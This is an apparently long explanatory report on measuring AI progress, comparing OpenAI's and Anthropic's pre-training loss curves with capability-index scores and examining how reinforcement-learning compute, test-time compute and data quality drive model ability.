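Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one. Even the earlier rate depends heavily on the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That drop alone was larger than the total fall of about 0.07 that a rate of 0.022 a year would give between late 2022 and February 2026.

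Pachocki wants companies to adopt loss as a common measure of progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises his reasons. Loss reflects a broad range of abilities in a single number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

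That last reason is limited by the forecasting problem, because a lower loss suggests that a model can do more but doesn't show which abilities it has gained. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The data do support a more general link between loss and ability. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning first.

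### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's Kaplan responded with his company's curve, which starts with Claude 1 at a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 0.295 in February 2024. The table shows later values that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, along with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
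| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
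| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models predict text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The choice of data affects the loss because some code is easier to predict than other code. The units matter just as much, since a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as 0.3 per character if a token averages three characters.

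Even comparing the shapes of the two curves takes some care. Between March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell by 24% at Anthropic (from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2) and by 16% at OpenAI (from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra). Both companies' loss figures include some irreducible loss, which may be larger for OpenAI's test code, so the percentages don't show which company improved more.

Anthropic's curve also has a less obvious break. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 with a loss of 0.250. It fell only slightly faster, by about 0.022 a year, between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. The unreleased models improved much faster, by 0.013 in three months. But they are dated by when Anthropic had them rather than when customers did, so adding them to a series of release dates makes the recent fall look steeper than it is.

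*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes an update to METR's analysis that compares the two companies' loss curves. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss stayed fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

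### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, and Anthropic uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But it is a poor guide to how capable the finished model will be. These are the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
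| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. At Anthropic, loss did not change across three Claude Sonnet models, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months.

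Kaplan attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). This is very likely the main cause, since OpenAI introduced long reasoning trained by RL with o1 and o3. But the comparison doesn't isolate RL. The o-series models also use far more test-time compute on each question, so the 22-point gain reflects both RL and the long reasoning that RL trained the models to use. Other parts of post-training changed as well. Most of the Sonnet gain came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode.

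Pre-training still affects these figures. GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither model reasons at length before answering, so GPT-4.5's better pre-trained base probably accounts for much of the difference. The table doesn't show how well that base would have done with o3's reinforcement learning.

The same mismatch appears among Anthropic's newest models, on a smaller scale. The unreleased model from August has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scores 3.6 points lower. It also scores below Opus 5.5, despite having a lower loss. Even so, the four most recent releases in the table rank in the same order by loss and by AECI. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks people's experience of the models.

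A handful of models can show that capability sometimes rises without a change in loss, but not how much of ordinary progress happens this way. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text written after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

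ECI = a − b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date in years)

The last term, c, is the number of points that models gain per year when the base model's loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that rate would remain if loss never fell, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

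Ivanov's rate is much lower than the rates at the two companies in 2024 and early 2025. From GPT-4o to o3, a period of about 11 months, OpenAI's models gained 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's three Sonnets gained about 16 points a year. The different index and the closed models may explain some of the gap, but a simpler reason is that Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the one-off gain from learning to reason at length.

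He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and 19 is a small sample. The release date is also a proxy for everything other than the base model's loss. That includes better RL, more test-time compute and possibly training on the outputs of stronger closed models, which frontier companies can't rely on in the same way.

### Why loss and capability sped up at different times

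Capabilities began improving faster about two years before OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI scores rose by about 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and the focus on RL increased. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time.

Epoch AI's later report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the result on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several steady and accelerating curves to past scores, then checked which best predicted scores they had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report again attributes to reasoning models.

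The pattern reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss started to fall several times faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break in trend. If loss reflects something like general ability, those scores should have accelerated too.

Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on December 5. They think models differ in how well they predict each token, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance to work through a problem, notice a mistake and try again. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by improving in either way. On this view, OpenAI's models have improved through different mixtures of the two over time.

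As a made-up example, suppose that better use of output tokens added 13 points to the index in 2025 and better prediction added 2. If they added 7 and 8 points in 2026, the index would rise by 15 points in both years, even though better prediction contributed four times as much in the second.

The explanation is plausible, but METR presents it as a hypothesis in an informal note that had less review than its research reports. It also depends on a coincidence, because progress in using output tokens has to slow down at about the time that progress in prediction speeds up, and by a similar amount. The hypothesis doesn't explain why this would happen, though it might if a company moved staff and compute from RL to pre-training. METR's explanation could be tested by making models answer without any written reasoning. If it is right, their scores should have started to rise faster in early 2026.

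The 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores came almost entirely from OpenAI, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread that began that year and is still running. Growth in Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people have attributed the later change to AI agents that help with AI research, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's doubling in 2024, when agents weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks whether both accelerations simply mark the point at which each company began large-scale RL for reasoning.

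If so, a company's capability scores can accelerate even when the pace of its pre-training doesn't change. But the data for each company are sparse and noisy, and one doubling at each of two companies is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Is the break in OpenAI's curve real?

Several people, including the philosopher Toby Ord, have questioned the steep fall. Ord thinks the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. One of his concerns, which Ivanov describes, is that OpenAI tests its models on code and recent models are trained with a greater focus on code, so their loss on code could fall quickly without a similar improvement on other text.

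The concern is reasonable, because a fixed test text favours models whose training data resemble it. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection), each made from three datasets. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and his estimate hardly changed with the choice of mixture. This suggests that code is a fair stand-in for other text among open models, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's training data changed more sharply in 2026 than the open models' did.

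OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. A small sample may not represent code in general, but every model was tested on the same one, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall in loss that continues over several models. Mowshowitz mentions the possible artefact but doubts that it explains the curve.

He also raises a problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token covers more text and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal about 0.81 per token on GPT-4's tokenizer, and an improvement of almost 0.1 would not appear in the chart.

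Such an error would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, and so exaggerate the acceleration. It would explain the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra only if OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

Others accept the fall but doubt that it shows a new pace of progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly where METR's two lines meet. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up further, using computing power it had built up in the meantime.

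gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the comparison between the companies well, since Anthropic's loss kept falling in 2024 and 2025 and has a weaker break in 2026. It also makes the average over the whole period more informative than either of METR's two slopes. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's slow rate but only about a quarter of its fast one.

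If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. The decline had not slowed by November 2026, when the unreleased model's loss was already 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### What scaling now means

Raschka reads OpenAI's figures as proof that pre-training has not reached a plateau, but he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

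It's also hard to work backwards from loss to compute. Suppose, as in the invented example in the previous section, that the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. The increase needed to get from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 then depends almost entirely on what the minimum is:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Loss above it, GPT-4o | Loss above it, GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase in compute needed |
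|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 17 times |
| 0.7 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 2,400 times |

Better data or a better network design could replace some or all of that compute. At Anthropic, such improvements seem to account for much of the progress. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that these include some that advanced the frontier. PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 2022, so a model trained with 10^26 would have used only 40 times as much compute.

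Kaplan argues that better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than loss is. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but companies also use it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. This matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

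In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out which improvements matter most. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. Ord has the same concern about OpenAI's chart.

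They found that better data made training 12.0 times more efficient over the six years, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. With a twelfth of the compute, a model trained on the 2025 data could match one trained on the 2019 data. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or nearly a doubling every year.

The data changed a lot over that time. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from much broader scrapes of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognize text that improves a model's performance.

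The 12-to-3.7 split may not hold for large models, which use millions of times more compute than these did. Patel and Han argue that a small model gains a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little room for knowledge, whereas a large one can learn from much more text, even if the average quality is lower. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because the developer runs out of new good text and has to repeat the same text many times.

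They also think their method undervalues work on model design. Much of that work makes larger training runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming extremely slow. A test on small models can't measure this benefit, because small models rarely have those problems.

If better data is the main source of progress in pre-training, the supply of text could become a limit, since developers can only improve a fixed collection so far. Companies already use a lot of synthetic data to get around this. Patel and Han did not test how well that works, but they see no particular reason to think it will fail. They also cite a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up the work of improving data. Much of that work consists of training models on different data and comparing the results, which AI agents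 could do themselves.

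## How does ability grow with compute spent on reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) leaves pre-training loss unchanged, so researchers have to measure its effects on tasks. The best-known early chart of RL compute against ability comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1. The chart plots o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, against training compute, and a second chart plots it against test-time compute. The finished model averaged 74% on the 2024 exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

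Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor. On the training chart, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% as compute increased a hundredfold, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. A developer who starts with one unit of compute needs nine more for the first 16 points and another 90 for the next 16. Each point therefore takes more compute than the last, even though the chart shows a steady rise. The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

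### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a formula that includes the bend. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The average pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as RL compute C increased:

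R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With invented numbers, here are two runs that start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%:

| RL compute | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
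|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| C_mid | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.6% | 60.0% |

When B is 1, the first two tenfold increases add 16 points each and the third adds only 3. A chart that stopped after the second increase would look much like o1's.

Pre-training loss also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but models approach it far more slowly. Well past the midpoint of the RL curve, the gap between the pass rate and its ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C^B, a power law like those for pre-training. In the best recipe that Khatri and colleagues found, B was about 2, so ten times the compute would remove about 99% of the remaining gap. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above the minimum. The comparison is loose because pass rate and loss are different quantities, but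 it suggests that a single model can get most of the available gain from RL within a few tenfold increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues also tried fitting an ordinary power law to the pass rate, and found the S-shaped curve much more stable.

The ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the training method, so a developer can raise it. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Allowing outputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, as did processing more problems in each training step. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Precision matters here because the programs that generate answers and the ones that update the model calculate slightly different token probabilities, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch.

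Other choices, such as how to average the training signal across answers and how to rescale the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model improved. The clearest example was letting the model keep writing answers while its parameters were being updated, which left fewer processors idle.

The two groups are not sharply divided. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed, even when the undone choice had moved the ceiling in the earlier tests. Three runs of the full recipe suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling.

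Short experiments can make the worse method look better. Smaller batches and shorter outputs were ahead early on but fell behind as compute increased. This is a good reason to fit the curve instead of comparing scores at the end of a short run. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to forecast the next 50,000, and the pass rate closely followed the forecast. For Scout, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast up to 45,000.

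These are extrapolations of less than threefold, whereas researchers have forecast pre-training loss across 300-fold gaps. Researchers can estimate the ceiling only once a run is long enough for its curve to start bending. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis and found that the reliability of forecasts depended on the training data and the subject of the test.

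### How much can a model learn from one reward?

Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is a very inefficient way to get information into a model, because the model may write thousands of tokens for a single reward.

Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A trained model can already predict much of that information from the context, so Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for the whole attempt, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt takes 10,000 tokens and 0.000001 if it takes a million.

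The reward carries a full bit only if the model passes half the time. In general, when the chance of passing is p, the average information in bits is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, a pass and a failure each carry one bit of information. At 1%, a pass carries 6.64 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, while a failure carries 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt, a twelfth of the amount at 50%. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, pre-training provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as RL at a 50% pass rate, and about 370,000 times as much at 1%.

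Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn only a small part of the available information. Some information is also much more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a website takes many bits to specify and is useful to almost nobody, but knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Graders can also give partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it.

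Developers can also keep the pass rate in a useful range. In a common form of RL, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. If all 16 get the same result, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. About 85% of groups of 16 contain no passes when the pass rate is 1%, while almost all contain both passes and failures when it is 50%.

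Khatri and colleagues left out groups in which every attempt got the same result, and stopped reusing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the ceiling when they tested it separately. Choosing problems well can avoid most of the information loss at very low or high pass rates, but it can't make a pass-or-fail reward carry more than one bit or shorten a task that requires a million tokens.

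DeepSeek's results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection. R1-Zero, the experiment that preceded the reasoning model R1, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and gives DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, 133.1. The 6.6-point gap is slightly more than the best non-reasoning models gained in a typical year. R1's additional fine-tuning and much longer answers account for some of the gap, but even part of a year's progress is a large gain from so little RL.

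Ord's explanation is that models learn narrow skills in depth from RL and a little of everything from pre-training. As training shifts toward RL, he expects them to gain fewer abilities that nobody trained them for. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raises a related doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He notes that companies train models to use particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't need to practice with every program they might use.

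The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning (RL) improves abilities beyond the tasks used in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Rising benchmark scores can't show how broad the gains are, because developers tend to choose RL tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

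### How to divide compute between pre-training and RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pre-training and start RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this trade-off in chess, where training takes little enough compute to try many combinations of the two. They pre-trained small language models to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

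The researchers tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. They estimated RL compute at 10N operations per token for a model with N parameters, compared with 6N in pre-training. The extra 4N covers generating the token and running a reference copy of the model, which is used to keep the model from changing too much.

The results fitted this formula:

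R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀(C_RL) − 20)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles the model solves on its first attempt. L is the pre-training loss, T the number of pre-training tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the value of R after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and g is the gain in R from each further tenfold increase in RL compute.

Pre-training improves both terms of the published fit. According to the fit, a model with a pre-training loss of 0.50 solves about 24% of the puzzles after 10^20 FLOP of RL, and one with a loss of 0.46 solves about 38%. Pre-training on ten times as many tokens also increases g by nearly 2 percentage points, so the model improves faster during RL. Shen and colleagues could train only the smallest models for long enough to estimate a ceiling. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for models with lower pre-training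 loss.

At the best split of a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and RL, moving a little from one to the other doesn't change the score. Each stage's share is therefore proportional to the points that a tenfold increase in its compute would add. Suppose ten times the pre-training compute would add 12 points and ten times the RL compute would add 3. RL should then get a quarter as much compute as pre-training, or 20% of the total.

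With a larger compute budget, pre-training has already brought the loss closer to its minimum, so another tenfold increase in pre-training compute might add only 9 points. RL now starts from a better model and might add 3.5 points. The best share of compute for RL rises to 3.5 / 12.5, or 28%.

Shen and colleagues' fitted law gives similar figures. The best share of compute for RL is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, RL on a weakly pre-trained model wasn't worth the compute. For solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, more pre-training was often the better use of compute, which bears on whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

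A frontier company can't use these percentages to decide how to divide its budget. The formula adds the same amount to the predicted score for every tenfold increase in RL compute, so it would eventually predict scores above 100%. It is a straight-line approximation to the middle of an S-shaped curve, and Shen and colleagues advise against using it far outside the range they measured. When they predicted each model size's results from the other sizes, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points for the largest models, which have 680 million parameters, and 1.3 to 1.7 for the smaller ones.

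The largest compute budget in the chess experiments was 10^21 FLOP, and PaLM used 2,500 times as much in 2022. Chess also has exact answers, uses a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and requires hardly any knowledge of the world. Even within chess, the score changes little near the best division of compute, so the exact split is uncertain.

The researchers did find the same two relationships in ordinary language. They pre-trained a model with a billion parameters mostly on mathematical text, saved copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and trained each copy on mathematics problems with RL. Copies with lower loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pre-training improved faster, so good pre-training probably makes RL more productive in general. The researchers tested only one model size, so they couldn't determine how the best division changes with the budget.

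### RL at the frontier

Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. For 2026, the main public figure is the SemiAnalysis estimate mentioned earlier, in which post-training takes 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by the end of the year and pre-training takes 7%. That is almost eight times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, a far higher ratio than in the chess experiments. But SemiAnalysis estimated compute use across whole companies, whereas Shen and colleagues divided the budget of a single model.

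Much of this compute goes towards things other than collecting more rewards. Lambert points out that long attempts take up a lot of memory. In the Microsoft AI data that Lambert showed, the median attempt at following an instruction took 2 minutes, while the median web-research task took 51 minutes. Lambert also points out that developers use other language models to grade work that a simple program can't check. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' written reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as generating the monitored reasoning.

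Growth in RL is the most common explanation for faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right that large-scale RL caused both OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, then OpenAI and later Anthropic each doubled their own rate of progress and took the lead, rather than the frontier as a whole doubling its rate twice.

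Epoch AI's scores fit this less neatly for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a reasoning mode, scored 141.8 in February 2025, 7.5 points above the version from four months earlier. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 2.6 points higher in August, but the score then rose 18 points in the ten months to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was already training reasoning models, so if RL caused this acceleration, its scale or quality must have increased a lot. AI agents that help with research could also have contributed, and the scores can't separate the two effects.

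Some of the growth in RL compute can't be repeated, because post-training can only take up so much of the total. In the SemiAnalysis estimate, its share of compute rises elevenfold, from 5% to 55%. Even if companies used all their compute for post-training, that share could rise by a factor of only 1.8 more. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a roughly fixed number of points, further gains will depend on more total compute, better methods or better training tasks.

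In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that better tasks would produce a sudden jump in ability. Some people expected one because, they argued, companies had scaled up RL with poor data. Redwood argued that companies had been improving their tasks all along, so the existing trend already included those gains. Better tasks could therefore sustain the rate of progress without increasing it.

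### Test-time compute beyond the amounts used in training

RL also affects how much a model can gain from test-time compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, then lets it use a million. Some models would do no better than with 100,000, while others would keep improving. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to keep improving with more compute per task than it ever used in training. He thinks o1 and R1 could not do this, and that companies only began to master it in the past year, perhaps only in some subjects.

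Tillman sets the training limit at the amount of compute per task that covers 99% of training compute, so that one unusually long training attempt doesn't change the result. He then describes a model by two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of that limit at which the model stops improving. The slope is the model's improvement beyond the limit divided by the improvement the earlier curve predicted. If a model scores 50 at the limit and 55 at ten times as much compute, where the earlier curve predicted 60, the slope is 0.5.

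Compute extrapolation, in which a model applies what it learned from short attempts to longer ones, would weaken Ord's objection to RL on long tasks. A million tokens of training provides at most one bit of information when used for a single attempt, but up to ten bits when split into ten attempts of 100,000 tokens. A model that can extrapolate needs less training on long attempts, which use the most compute per bit. Tillman expects extrapolation to be easiest in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can often check whether it is making progress.

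It would also make tests for dangerous abilities harder to interpret. A model might fail at every compute budget available to the testers but succeed for someone who uses a hundred times more. Outsiders usually can't tell how likely this is, because they don't know how much compute the developer used per task in training.

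## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) can create abilities comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

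R1-Zero also gave steadily longer answers and increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when rechecking its reasoning. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without anyone teaching it.

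One of the jumps in R1-Zero's training came simply from a higher limit on answer length. Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the limit to about 65,000 tokens.

Self-correction also didn't begin with RL. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite several studies that trace it to base models. They also sampled from a base model 2,048 answers to the hardest AIME questions, and some of the correct ones were long and went back over earlier steps.

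These habits seem to affect how much a model gains from RL. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that rarely checked their work or backtracked improved less from the same RL. Further pre-training on text with many examples of these habits greatly increased the gains.

### Giving the base model more attempts

To test whether RL creates abilities, Yue and colleagues gave base models many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raised the success rate to 90%, the improvement would look like a new ability on an ordinary test.

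In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model solves each of 50 problems 40% of the time, each of another 40 only 2% of the time, and the last 10 never. After RL, the model solves each of the first 50 problems 90% of the time and each of 30 of the harder ones 10% of the time. It can no longer solve the other 10 harder problems, and it still never solves the last 10.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | RL model's pass@k |
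|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 48% |
| 16 | 61% | 74% |
| 64 | 79% | 80% |
| 256 | 90% | 80% |

The RL model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it with enough attempts because it can occasionally solve ten problems that the RL model lost the ability to solve during RL.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

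The researchers also compared RL with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, regardless of how many attempts both were given. They concluded that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, while the RL methods they tested only make a model use its existing ones more reliably.

The crossing curves are strong evidence about those RL runs, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker. The researchers examined only two problems to show that the RL models' solutions were already likely under the base model. The programming and visual tests started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't isolate what pre-training contributed.

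### Lucky guesses and longer training

Pass@k can overstate what a base model can do, because with enough attempts the model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

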